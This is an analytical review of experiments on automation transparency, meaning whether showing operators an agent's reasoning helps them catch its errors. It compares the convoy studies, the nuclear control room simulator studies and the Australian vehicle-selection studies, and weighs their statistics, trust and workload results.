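Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city. An agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour whenever the convoy neared a possible hazard, and the participant accepted the detour or kept to the original route. A commander sent messages about whether hazards were real or had cleared. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for hostile figures and answer questions about the situation. Each person made 18 route decisions over three half-hour missions. RoboLeader was wrong in six of the 18 decisions, but participants could always work out the right answer from the other information.

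Wright and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20. RoboLeader gave one group only its recommendation. It gave the second group the reason as well, such as dense fog. The third group also saw the age of the report behind it, such as one hour, which was meant to make people think about the quality of the information.

People who saw no reason for the recommendations accepted an average of 3.25 of the six bad ones. Those who saw the reason accepted about 1.1, and those who saw both the reason and the report's age accepted 2.65. The group that saw the reason but not the age differed from each of the other two by a statistically significant amount. All three groups did about equally well at accepting good recommendations, so seeing the reason helped people catch many more errors, and adding the report's age removed most of that improvement.

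In a second experiment with 60 new participants, the map showed hazards on the proposed detour as well as on the original route. RoboLeader's explanations were also longer, listing each hazard and how much weight it had carried. This time, neither the reasons nor the age of the reports significantly affected people's decisions.

The table below compares these results with those of Mercado and colleagues. The rates for the convoy experiments come from the average numbers of errors, and sensitivity and bias come from the average rates.

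| Experiment and display | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado: plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Mercado: plus reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| Mercado: plus uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| Convoy 1: recommendation only | 93% | 46% | 78% | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Convoy 1: plus reason | 91% | 81% | 87% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
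| Convoy 1: plus age of report | 94% | 56% | 82% | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Convoy 2: recommendation only | 69% | 83% | 73% | 1.5 | +0.2 |
| Convoy 2: plus reasons | 68% | 85% | 74% | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| Convoy 2: plus age of reports | 74% | 75% | 74% | 1.3 | 0.0 |

In the first convoy experiment, seeing RoboLeader's reason made people better at telling good advice from bad and less inclined to agree with everything. In the second experiment, people rejected most bad recommendations even when RoboLeader explained nothing, presumably because they could see the hazards on both routes. But they also rejected nearly a third of the good ones, and with every display their overall accuracy was lower than in the first experiment. The pattern of errors depended more on what operators could see of the world than on what they could see of the agent. This comparison is weaker than those within each experiment, since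 Wright and colleagues did not assign people to the two experiments at random and the second task involved more conflicting information.

The report's age may have done harm either by overloading people or by being ambiguous. Wright and colleagues predicted beforehand that the fullest display would overload people and so make them accept more bad advice. Bhaskara also suspects that too much information overwhelms the operator. But the last group in the first experiment reported no more workload than the others, and eye measurements showed no sign of it either. A few extra words per message are also unlikely to cause overload. Wright and colleagues also suggest that people deferred to the agent because they could not tell whether an hour-old report of fog was still good. This is more plausible, but nobody asked the participants how they had interpreted the times.

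Decision times don't settle whether people were complacent, meaning that they let the agent decide for them. Wright and colleagues had planned to treat quick decisions as a sign of complacency, but in the first experiment, the group that saw only the reason accepted bad advice least often and, when it did, most quickly.

### What counted as high transparency

Bhaskara sorted the displays in these experiments into low, medium, high and very high transparency. The medium displays all added the agent's reasons, but what the high and very high displays added differed considerably between experiments. The table includes two earlier experiments that Wright led in 2015, in which people chose routes for a squad of soldiers on foot.

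| Experiment | Added at "high" | Added at "very high" |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado, vehicle planning | Uncertainty about the plan | No such display |
| Stowers, vehicle planning | Projected success of each plan | Uncertainty, with the agent's assumptions |
| Selkowitz, supply robot | Predicted use of resources | Uncertainty |
| Wright 2015, squad on foot | Predicted effect of each route on resources | No such display |
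| Wright 2017, convoy | Age of the report behind the recommendation | No such display |

A statement such as "high transparency improved trust" therefore means different things across these studies. The high-transparency display showed uncertainty in Mercado and colleagues' study, but showed forecasts without uncertainty in Selkowitz and colleagues' study.

Wright and colleagues tested displays only at level 2 of the SAT model, so the convoy result is not evidence that operators do worse at level 3. The displays had no forecasts and no statement of how confident the agent was. The age of a report is another fact about the agent's reasoning, and the first experiment shows that disclosing this fact can do harm. That is a problem for the idea that more disclosure is better.

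In the 2018 paper, the model's developers conclude that reasoning information must be unambiguous. This is sensible design advice but a weak defence of the model, because no experiment could count against the model if every harmful disclosure is classed as ambiguous. The model also gives designers no way to predict which facts operators will find ambiguous or what harm the ambiguity will do. Wright and colleagues did expect the report's age to seem ambiguous, but they predicted that it would make people worse at judging the convoy's future safety. In the first experiment, the people who saw the report's age were, if anything, the best of the three groups at this.

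### Whether the tests validated the model

Skraaning and colleagues judged that it would be "premature to accept SAT as either verified or validated". Their report credits the model to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, but it came from the Army's. They were clearly right about verification. The "high" displays differed from one another, and the supply robot's basic display included reasoning information, which is the kind of inconsistency they objected to. Their case on validation is stronger for some outcomes than for others.

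#### Performance

Skraaning and colleagues found the best support for the model in task performance and trust, but called the evidence "fickle". Bhaskara found that giving reasons tended to improve performance, but adding more information did not reliably improve it further. Mercado and colleagues' result for correct rejections was the exception.

The 2015 experiments on squad routes gave the model patchy support. Participants tried to reach the destination using as few resources as possible, and neither the reasons nor the predictions changed their total use of resources in either experiment. In the second experiment, the squad also had a robot that used fuel and battery power. People who saw only colour-coded routes used the most fuel, but those who saw reasons and predictions used more than those who saw reasons alone. Battery use did not differ. Because only one of several outcomes varied,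 the difference in fuel use could well be due to chance. Skraaning and colleagues cite this study as an example both of results that match the model's predictions and of results that don't.

The results of Mercado and colleagues are much stronger than that, and so is the effect of reasons in the first convoy experiment. The complaint that the researchers included no baseline is fair for Stowers and colleagues, whose sparsest display already gave reasons, but the convoy group that saw only a recommendation was a proper control for the effect of giving reasons. Critics can point out, however, that the same research team, with the same agent, then found no benefit from reasons once operators could see the hazards on both routes.

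The developers partly concede this. They summarize the second convoy experiment as showing that reasons hurt people with a high potential for complacency more than they helped anyone. The developers had measured this potential with a questionnaire on attitudes to automation. Training or selecting operators might therefore matter as much as the display, although the subgroups compared were small.

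#### Situation awareness

The model takes its name and structure from situation awareness, but the researchers seldom measured situation awareness. Bhaskara found only one study that did, the supply robot study. Skraaning and colleagues accept that the study found some of the predicted effects but dismiss them as small, although they print the effect sizes as η² = 0.6 to 0.7.

Those numbers can't be right. η² (eta squared) is the share of the variation in scores associated with the choice of display, and 60 per cent would be a very large effect. The 2018 paper gives 0.061 and 0.066, so the decimal point is almost certainly one place off. By the usual rule of thumb, an η² of about 0.06 is a medium effect, so "small" slightly understates even the corrected figures.

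Other results give more support to the sceptics. In the first convoy experiment, the three groups scored about the same on comprehension questions. People who saw the age of the reports knew more about their surroundings than those who saw only the reason, but they also accepted more bad recommendations. Wright and colleagues suspect that watching their surroundings distracted them from the route decisions. *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (2015), an experiment on supervising a robot in simulated towns, found that a more transparent display did not improve situation awareness. Skraaning and colleagues cite another null result, from a 2020 experiment by Guznov and colleagues on supervising a robot as it followed a path. The forecasts on the supply robot's display are the only clear success.

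#### Workload and time

Skraaning and colleagues describe most of the workload results as insignificant and weak, but it isn't obvious what result would have confirmed the model. Chen and colleagues expected extra information to increase workload, as did Wright and colleagues. Mercado and colleagues found no increase and presented this as a favorable result, since people performed better without a higher workload. The same null result can therefore count as a failed prediction or as a benefit.

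The tests also do not rule out drawbacks to transparency. Wright and colleagues calculated that 60 participants gave them an 83 per cent chance of detecting a medium-to-large difference, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. There is some evidence that transparency slows people's responses. Response times rose in the study by Stowers and colleagues and in the second of the 2015 experiments on squad routes, but not in the study by Mercado and colleagues. A few extra seconds may not matter when planning a search, but they could under fire, and Bhaskara notes that none of the studies tested whether transparency still helps under time pressure.

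#### Trust

Bhaskara found the trust results inconsistent. In Mercado and colleagues' study, reasons alone did not raise trust, but reasons with uncertainty did. In Selkowitz and colleagues' study, forecasts raised trust, and adding uncertainty did not raise it further. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which summarises two of the laboratory's studies, likewise reports that trust stopped rising once the display included uncertainty.

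In the first convoy experiment, the group that performed best trusted the agent least. On a trust scale from 12 to 84, people who saw the reason for the agent's recommendation averaged 54, compared with 59 for those who saw only the recommendation and 62 for those who saw the recommendation, the reason and the report's age. Only the difference between 54 and 62 was statistically significant. Wright and colleagues interpreted the lower score as a sign that people had become more critical, and concluded that access to the agent's reasoning appears to help operators calibrate their trust.

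That is a reasonable interpretation, but other papers from the programme draw the same conclusion from the opposite result. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust* (2015), people who saw more information about a robot reported higher trust in it, and the paper concludes that the display is effective for "appropriate trust calibration". Both conclusions could be true if people had trusted the robot too little and RoboLeader too much. But the researchers never compared people's trust with how much trust each machine warranted, so they could describe either a rise or a fall as better calibration.

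The developers' strongest claim about calibration, in the 2018 paper, is that trust was "best calibrated" with Mercado and colleagues' fullest display. The claim does not use the questionnaires and means only that people made the right decisions, so it adds nothing to the hit and correct rejection rates. Bhaskara makes the related complaint that none of the studies measured whether people had formed a more accurate picture of how the agent worked, although the theory says that this leads to calibrated trust.

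The two best experiments could not test calibration well, because the agent's reliability never changed and so there was no change in capability for trust to follow. Mercado and colleagues' planner was right in five missions out of eight with every display, and RoboLeader was right in two out of three. A direct test would have given some participants an agent that was right 90% of the time and others one that was right 60% of the time, and shown some people in each group a sparse display and the rest a full one. If the model is correct, the difference in trust between the good agent and the poor one should be larger among people with the full display.

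## Experiments with licensed crews in nuclear control room simulators

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with crews of licensed nuclear plant operators, who train for years and work with automation every day. Mercado and colleagues' planning experiment, by contrast, used college students rather than military planners. The crews ran a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant and its control room, with displays that varied in how much they showed about the automation. Showing more helped in the first two experiments but had no clear benefit in the third, where the crews did worse on some measures.

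Skraaning and Jamieson tested the principle that operators should be able to see directly what automation is responsible for, what it can do, what its current goal is and what effect it is having. This principle is older and broader than the SAT model, which they later judged unvalidated, and they did not build these displays to fit the model's levels.

### Automation of single components

A nuclear plant contains many automatic devices that each act on one component or a small group of them. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe five kinds:

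- Interlocks block certain actions in safety-critical situations.
- Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature, pressure and power.
- Limitations keep the plant within set operating values.
- Protections keep it within set safety values.
- Programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order.

Automatic controllers can mislead a crew that cannot see what they are doing. If the flow through a pipe drops, for example, a valve may have jammed, or a controller may have closed it for a good reason. The flow meter gives the same reading in both cases, but the crew should intervene only if the valve has jammed.

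In experiments 1 and 2, the transparent interface showed automatic activity next to the component concerned, had separate displays for following controllers and programs in detail, and gave feedback in words. The results below for all three experiments come from *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments.

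| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Devices on components | Devices on components | Software that ran the whole plant |
| Response to upsets | Faster | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detection of deviations | Better | Better | Worse |
| Achievement of goals | Better | Better | No difference |
| Situation awareness | No difference | Better when feedback explained causes | No difference |
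| Workload | Lower | Lower | No difference |

In experiment 1, operators learned from the feedback which equipment had failed but not why. Their performance improved, but their ratings of their own situation awareness did not. In experiment 2, those ratings rose when the feedback also included the cause. This seems to support the first link of the causal chain, from disclosure to understanding, and the idea behind level 2 of the SAT model, that people need reasons as well as facts.

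However, the measure was a self-rating questionnaire, and van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that it measures people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. The performance results are more convincing because they include response times and detected deviations, which don't depend on how informed people felt.

The workload result is also more favourable than any in the Army's research. Operators rated their tasks as less complex even though they had more to look at. A plausible reason is that the display saved them from having to infer what the automation was doing from its effects on the plant.

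Little of this evidence concerns trust. Skraaning and Jamieson list "more appropriate trust" among the expected benefits of transparency, but they claim to have validated only benefits to human performance. Experiments 1 and 2 therefore support the claim that disclosure improves performance, but they don't show that it does so by calibrating trust.

### An earlier account of the first two experiments

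The first two experiments are probably much older than the 2019 paper. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) describes two closely related experiments at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, where Skraaning works. Licensed operators in a full-scale simulator handled two types of automation malfunction. One interface gave them explicit graphical and verbal feedback on what the automatic system was doing, while with the other they had to infer this themselves. These experiments closely match experiments 1 and 2, and *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) reports that the project later reanalysed its simulator experiments from 1997 to 2010.

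If these are the same experiments, the two accounts differ on the first one. In that experiment, Britt and colleagues found that the interface had "no clear effect" on how well the operators and the automation performed together. They recommended changes to the interface based on the results, and then found a clear effect in the second experiment. Skraaning and Jamieson count both experiments as apparent validation.

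Both accounts could be correct. A combined score for operators and automation can stay the same while response times improve, and a later analysis can find real effects that an earlier one missed. But a reanalysis also gives researchers more outcomes to choose from, which makes a chance finding more likely. Experiment 2 is therefore the better evidence, because the researchers had revised the interface and the benefit appeared in both analyses.

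### Automation that ran the plant

Experiment 3 took place at Halden in 2009. The automation now carried out the operating procedures itself, rather than regulating individual valves and pumps. It took the plant from a cold start to 50 per cent of reactor power and did basic monitoring for deviations. The crew watched and stepped in when a system failed. According to slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, the operators were unfamiliar with automation that actively controlled the whole plant.

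Without the transparent displays, crews had to infer what the automation was doing from the state of the plant. The transparent condition added two displays devoted to the automation, which showed the part of a sequence that was running, any alerts, the actions still to come, and a record of past and current activity. This is extensive disclosure by the standards of the models, since it covers the agent's current actions, plans and history.

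Crews with these displays were no better at reaching their goals or responding to upsets, and they rated their own performance no higher. They also detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often, which together suggest that they were paying less attention to the plant. Fewer checks alone might have been harmless, because an operator who can read what the automation is doing has less to look up.

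Jamieson and Skraaning searched the 2009 data for signs that crews in this position had lost track of events altogether, which human factors specialists call being "out of the loop". Experts narrowed the cases of unusually poor performance down to 17 probable ones, but Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline was absent. The crews may have been keeping up reasonably well without the extra displays, which could explain why the displays didn't help, but not why they did harm.

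### Why the benefits did not carry over

Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency seems to work for component-level automation, but that designers should not assume it works for "agent-oriented" automation. This distinction makes some sense. Component-level disclosure gives the operator a specific fact about something they are already looking at, such as whether a controller closed a valve. Agent-level disclosure describes a plan covering many components over hours, and the operator must work out which part of it matters now.

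But the kind of automation was only one of several things that changed between the second experiment and the third.

The earlier interface showed much of its information beside the component it concerned, whereas the later one showed the agent's activity on separate screens. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate screens grabbed attention and that operators could not easily monitor the plant and the agent at once. However, the earlier interface also had dedicated displays for controllers and programs, so the two designs were not completely different in this respect.

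The operators' job also changed from running the plant to supervising an agent that ran it. They had no experience of supervising in this way, so they may not have learned when to look at the agent displays and when to ignore them. A few weeks of practice might have removed the harm, or even produced a benefit.

Skraaning and colleagues later cited the 2009 experiment as a demonstration that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks. The evidence fits distraction better than overload, since the crews reported no more workload with the agent displays than without them. An operator can read a list of upcoming actions without strain and still miss a falling water level. Records of where the operators looked would help distinguish the two explanations. If those who watched the agent displays most also missed the most deviations, distraction would be the likely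 cause.

The 2009 experiment also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity. Crews that were short-staffed or had a harder scenario may have had less attention to spare for the agent displays. If so, the average result would not show this difference between conditions.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary both the type of automation and where the disclosure appears. Some crews would supervise component-level automation and others a plant-wide agent, and half of each group would see the disclosure inside their normal plant displays and half on separate screens. If displaying the agent's activity next to the pumps and valves it was operating helped crews, the problem would be the separate screens. If displaying it helped in neither place, Skraaning and Jamieson's distinction would look much stronger.

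Evidence from ships suggests that disclosure about an agent can help professionals in some settings. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a thesis built on papers by van de Merwe and colleagues, includes an experiment in which 34 navigators supervised a collision-avoidance system for ships. Transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their workload. Avoiding a collision is a much narrower job than starting a reactor, and the agent's reasoning concerns nearby ships that the navigator is already watching. The trouble in experiment 3 may therefore have come from the breadth of the agent's work, or from where the crew had to look to follow it, rather than from agents as such.

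### What expert crews add and what they cost

Only four of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used people who were experts in the task. Two of these used ordinary car drivers, one used airline pilots, and one used nuclear operators. Professionals know the plant, and a realistic task also gives them other work that they can neglect. If participants only had to follow the agent, looking at its display would not take time from other work, and the harm in experiment 3 could not have appeared.

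The main drawback of experiments with licensed crews is their small sample size. Licensed crews are scarce, and each crew counts as one unit in the analysis, regardless of its size, because its members work together. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues tested a different type of display with six licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, as reported in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*.

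An experiment with six crews can reliably detect only large effects. If each crew uses both displays and the researchers apply the usual 5 per cent significance test, a rough calculation shows that the average difference between displays must be about 1.4 times its standard deviation across crews to give an 80 per cent chance of detection. If the average difference is only half the standard deviation, which psychologists would call a medium effect, the chance is about one in six. Running each crew through several scenarios makes its scores more precise, but the sample is still six crews.

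For this reason, the "no difference" results from small simulator experiments deserve little weight, including those for situation awareness and workload in experiment 3. Low statistical power less easily explains the decline in detecting deviations, but a small sample can also produce a misleading positive result, and nobody has repeated this finding with other crews.

Realism also makes it hard to vary one thing at a time. In a 1998 Halden experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed six realistic scenarios and classified them by how much automation each involved. The researchers deliberately let the amount of automation vary along with the rest of the scenario, as it does in real plants. When Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed the data, they tried to check the classification against records of what the automation and the operators had done. They subtracted the number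 of manual actions from the number of automatic ones, and tried the same with durations. Depending on the formula, almost any classification of a scenario was possible. Nobody could then tell whether a difference in performance came from the automation or from the rest of the scenario.

Skraaning and Jamieson accept these drawbacks because they doubt results from simple laboratory tasks. In a reply to a critic, they write that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, human factors models "have shown little utility in predicting performance outcomes". That record is a fair reason to distrust the laboratory results, but it is weaker evidence against the models themselves, since an experiment with a handful of crews will often miss an effect that a model predicted correctly.

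Others have tried to combine the two approaches. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes systematic experiments with real operators and full, dynamic scenarios as "challenging". It ran three baseline experiments, then a fourth with formerly licensed operators to see whether the findings would generalise. Halden has also moved towards smaller studies. Skraaning describes a compact simulator of a small modular reactor in which operators work alone and face automation failures, such as automatic systems that work against each other or mask a fault in the plant. Testing operators individually makes each one a separate data point, but it removes the chance for crew members to catch one another's oversights.

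### The Boeing 737 MAX

Accidents provide realistic evidence but no experimental control. The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had added MCAS, a hidden function that pushed the nose down, to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s despite its larger engines. Its designers considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed, then merged it with the failure indicator for another system. In *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe (2022) call the case a catastrophic failure of transparency.

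The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the harm hidden automation can do, but they can't show how much a transparent display would have helped, because there was no comparison group of pilots who had the same sensor fault and a display of what MCAS was doing. Pilots had also received no training on MCAS, and Skraaning and colleagues raise the possibility that poor maintenance and an overloaded cockpit interface contributed. By some accounts, Boeing told pilots about MCAS after the first crash, and the second happened anyway. This is weak evidence against transparency, because a paragraph in a bulletin is very different from a clear signal in the cockpit, but it does show that the crashes can be interpreted in several ways.

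MCAS also resembles the automation in experiments 1 and 2 far more than the agent in experiment 3, because it was a single function acting on one part of the aircraft, the stabiliser at the tail. A signal that MCAS was moving the stabiliser would have been the kind of component-level disclosure that had already helped crews at Halden. Designers cannot learn from the crashes how to display an agent that flies the whole aircraft.

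## The Australian experiments on choosing uninhabited vehicles

Psychologists at the University of Western Australia gave up the nuclear studies' realism and trained operators so that they could repeat one simple task with large samples. More than 600 people took part in the five experiments that supply most of the numbers below. The decision aid also errs often enough to show how people handle wrong advice. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group advised on the displays. It also put A$24,190 into the early work between 2018 and 2020, according to the University of Western Australia's *Investigating automation transparency effects on UXV command and control*.

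In most of these experiments, people who saw more of the aid's reasoning accepted more of its correct recommendations but caught no more of its mistakes.

### The task

On each mission, the participant sends one of two uninhabited vehicles to a search area. The choice depends on how long each vehicle will take to arrive, how easily others can discover it, and how much fuel it will use. Lower scores are better on all three capabilities. Each capability has a weight, and the better vehicle is the one that scores lower on capabilities that make up more than half of the total weight. Environmental factors such as rain or traffic change some of the scores, but only if their symbols lie on a vehicle's path.

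Here is an invented mission:

| Capability | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to destination | 45% | 20 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Discoverability | 45% | 30 | 35 |
| Fuel consumption | 10% | 50 | 40 |

On these figures, vehicle 1 is better on time and discoverability, which together carry 90 per cent of the weight. But a thunderstorm on its path adds 14 minutes to its journey. Vehicle 2 is then the right choice because it is better on time and fuel, with 55 per cent of the weight.

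A decision aid called the Recommender makes the same calculation and presents its choice as Plan A. The participant accepts Plan A or picks Plan B, usually with a time limit of 24 to 60 seconds, and then learns whether the decision was correct.

The Recommender makes mistakes by leaving out a relevant factor or getting its size wrong. If it leaves out the storm, or adds 4 minutes instead of 14, it recommends vehicle 1. If it adds 10 minutes, its calculation is wrong but it still recommends vehicle 2. The researchers include some missions like this last one so that people can't succeed by rejecting Plan A whenever they spot a mistake.

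In most of the experiments, the sparser display shows only how the Recommender weighs the three capabilities. The fuller display also labels each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each capability and draws the scores as bars. A symbol above a bar marks each factor the Recommender took into account, with the amount that factor added or subtracted. Anyone who compares the bars with the map can therefore see that the Recommender left out the storm.

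The researchers equate the sparser display with level 1 of the SAT model and the fuller one with all three levels. The match is loose because they count the effects of the weather as projected outcomes (level 3), while another designer could reasonably call them part of the Recommender's reasoning (level 2). The experiments test whether showing an aid's calculation helps, but their results can't be attributed to a particular SAT level.

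### Early results and higher stakes

An early experiment, reported by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021, counted against the model. When the aid disclosed more, people agreed with it more readily and rejected fewer of its wrong recommendations. Tatasciore and colleagues, summarising the experiment, report that sensitivity (the ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones) also got worse, so the greater tendency to agree was only part of the problem.

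Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, used money to make some decisions riskier than others. Participants could check recommendations with a calculator, but each use cost them part of their earnings. On high-risk decisions, they checked more often and rejected more of the wrong recommendations. Greater transparency did not make decisions more accurate, but it led participants to check less and removed the extra time they otherwise spent on high-risk decisions.

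Loft and his co-authors count the drop in checking as a benefit. That is fair, since people made equally accurate decisions with less effort. But a calculator gives an independent check, whereas the display shows the aid's own reasoning. Relying on the display instead of the calculator is safe only if people examine that reasoning critically.

### Busy and hurried operators

Later results were more favourable. In 2023, Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft gave some participants a second task at the same time. Fuller disclosure improved sensitivity, mainly because people accepted correct advice more often, but it did not prevent the second task from impairing their performance.

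Tatasciore and Loft found the same for time pressure in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. They gave people either 25 or 12 seconds per mission, which answers Bhaskara's earlier complaint that nobody had tested transparency under time pressure. Greater transparency improved accuracy and raised trust, but time pressure reduced accuracy by as much as it did with the less transparent display.

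In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the fuller display raised hits by about five percentage points and left correct rejections almost unchanged. That is four more correct decisions per 100 missions, nearly all from accepting good advice. People also decided a second faster, in 10.7 seconds instead of 11.7, and reported slightly less workload.

The gain looks smaller when compared with how people performed without the aid. In 20 unaided training missions, the same participants chose the right vehicle about 83 per cent of the time. With the aid and the sparser display they scored about 82 or 83 per cent, so the aid did not improve their accuracy. With the fuller display they scored about 86 or 87 per cent. Even this comparison may overstate the aid's benefit, because participants had had more practice by the time they used it.

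### Varying the aid's reliability

The Army's best experiments kept the agent's reliability constant, but Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) varied it in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. They randomly assigned 193 people to a Recommender that was reliable on either 65 or 90 per cent of missions, and to one of two displays. The medium-transparency display showed the Recommender's final scores, and the high-transparency display added the factors and amounts behind them.

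People rated their trust in the good aid at 3.14 on a five-point scale and in the poor aid at 2.30. The SAT model predicts that a fuller display widens this gap, but the display had no detectable effect on the gap or on overall trust.

This is the most direct test of calibration in the series, and the prediction failed, but the test was not decisive. The researchers told participants roughly how reliable their aid was and gave feedback after every mission, so participants had other ways to learn how much to trust it. Both displays also revealed some of the aid's reasoning. With about 48 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of a few tenths of a point.

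Gegoff and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the fuller display improved trust calibration. They base this on the hit rate, which averaged 94 per cent with the fuller display and 88 per cent with the medium one. With the medium display, the hit rate was much lower for the poor aid than for the good one, while with the fuller display it was about equally high for both. They again infer calibrated trust from behaviour, although they measured trust separately and found no such effect.

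The hit rate also had an unusual definition. Participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the Recommender's information was accurate, and an acceptance counted as a hit only if both answers were right. Someone who accepted correct advice but overlooked a harmless mistake in the calculation therefore scored a miss. The fuller display makes such mistakes easier to find, so part of the improvement may come from participants spotting more mistakes rather than rejecting good advice less often.

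Disclosure had no overall effect on correct rejections. With the fuller display, people rejected 76 per cent of the poor aid's wrong recommendations but only 65 per cent of the good aid's. That fits the idea that people scrutinise a reliable aid less. However, the good aid made at most 12 wrong recommendations per person, and the effect of reliability did not differ significantly between displays.

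### Information without recommendations

In all these experiments, participants saw the extra information alongside a recommendation. Some researchers argue that recommendations discourage people from examining the information, and that operators might do better with the information alone. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) varied the two independently. They assigned 142 students to receive no extra information, a medium amount or a high amount. Each student completed 60 missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5 per cent of the time, and 60 without.

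The two groups with extra information also had to judge whether it was accurate. They were right on 94 per cent of missions without recommendations and 93 per cent with them. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.04) and supports the worry about recommendations, but it is only about one mission in a hundred. Recommendations also raised the share of correct vehicle choices from 85 to 89 per cent. On this evidence, removing them would worsen vehicle choices more than it would improve judgements of accuracy.

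The experiment may understate how much scrutiny declines in ordinary use, because participants had to make a judgement about the information after every mission and then learned whether they were right. Operators who aren't asked such questions have less reason to keep checking the information.

With recommendations, people who had extra information chose the right vehicle 91 per cent of the time, four or five percentage points more often than people without it. Without recommendations, the information made no detectable difference. A direct comparison of the two effects was not significant (*p* = 0.28), so the difference between them could be due to chance and doesn't show that the information helps only when it accompanies advice.

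The 2025 experiment's results on speed also cast doubt on a finding from the 2023 experiment on reliability, in which people took 13.5 seconds per correct decision with the fuller display and 18.0 with the medium one. Their workload was lower with the fuller display too, at 53.0 out of 100 instead of 57.6. The 2025 experiment found a similar difference in speed, 15.7 seconds against 19.9, but people with no extra information needed only 14.2. The medium display may therefore have slowed people down, with the fuller one making up most of the lost time. Part of the delay may come from having to judge the extra information, which the group without it did not have to do. The one-second gain in the 2024 experiment is safer evidence because people had no such task and the comparison display was sparser.

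Some people may also benefit more than others from a fuller display. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports that disclosure improved accuracy only for people who were good at keeping their attention on relevant information. The experiment on recommendations used the same three levels of disclosure and also measured attention control, though its paper did not report those results. The two papers may therefore describe the same participants, so it would be unwise to count them as independent evidence.

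### Letting people choose

People might study information more carefully if they have asked for it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* tested this in two experiments with an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time. In some missions the researchers fixed how much information the aid displayed, and in others participants chose between the sparser and the fuller display.

In the first experiment, 73 students chose the fuller display on 39 per cent of missions. In the second, 88 students chose it on 43 per cent. Individual students differed widely. In the second experiment, 21 never asked for the fuller display and 12 always did. Students in the first experiment asked for it more often on missions that they had rated as difficult, but not on missions where a mistake would cost them more money. The higher stakes did not make them more accurate either, unlike in Loft and colleagues' study.

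Letting people choose the display did not improve accuracy over either fixed display. It raised workload in the first experiment but not in the second. The researchers could not tell whether the fuller display had helped on the missions where people chose it, because those missions were probably harder.

More surprisingly, the fixed fuller display did not significantly improve sensitivity over the fixed sparser one. In the first experiment it raised hits from 88 to 92 per cent, but it also strengthened people's tendency to agree (*c* moved from −0.30 to −0.48). The researchers had mixed sparse and full missions and given people six seconds to study each mission before the advice appeared. Both features might have weakened the benefit, so the researchers removed them for the second experiment.

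There, the overall test for sensitivity across the three conditions narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07), and hits rose again. Among people on their final block of missions, those with the fuller display had higher sensitivity than those with the sparser one, but there was no difference among people on their first block. Perhaps people need practice before they can use the extra information, which would be a reason not to judge such a display on a first trial.

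### The pooled result

The researchers then combined these two experiments with four earlier ones from the same series. They used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Across all six experiments, the fuller display improved hits and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and raised trust. It also made people more inclined to agree, and it did not improve correct rejections.

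The pooled analysis makes the second experiment look less like a failure. When the researchers compared only the fixed fuller and sparser displays, the 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity excluded zero. The "null" result reported for that experiment thus depends partly on the researchers' decision to test all three conditions together first.

However, the pooled analysis omits at least one unfavourable result. All four earlier experiments in it showed better sensitivity with fuller disclosure, so they cannot include the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, in which sensitivity was worse with fuller disclosure. Loft was an author of both papers. A difference in design might justify the omission, but according to the paper reporting the pooled analysis, such analyses should include every result obtained, "not just the positive cases".

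According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's summary of *Adaptable Automation Transparency* for practitioners, greater transparency "improves human accuracy of automation use". This reasonably describes the pooled accuracy result, but a designer who wants people to catch the machine's errors could easily misread it.

| Experiment | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Sensitivity |
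|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | Rose from 88% to 94% (strict definition) | No overall change | Not reported |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | Rose from 86% to 91% | 72% and 73% | Rose from 1.81 to 2.15 |
| *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, first experiment | Rose from 88% to 92% | No significant change | No change |
| *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, second experiment | Rose | No change | Rose only in the last block |
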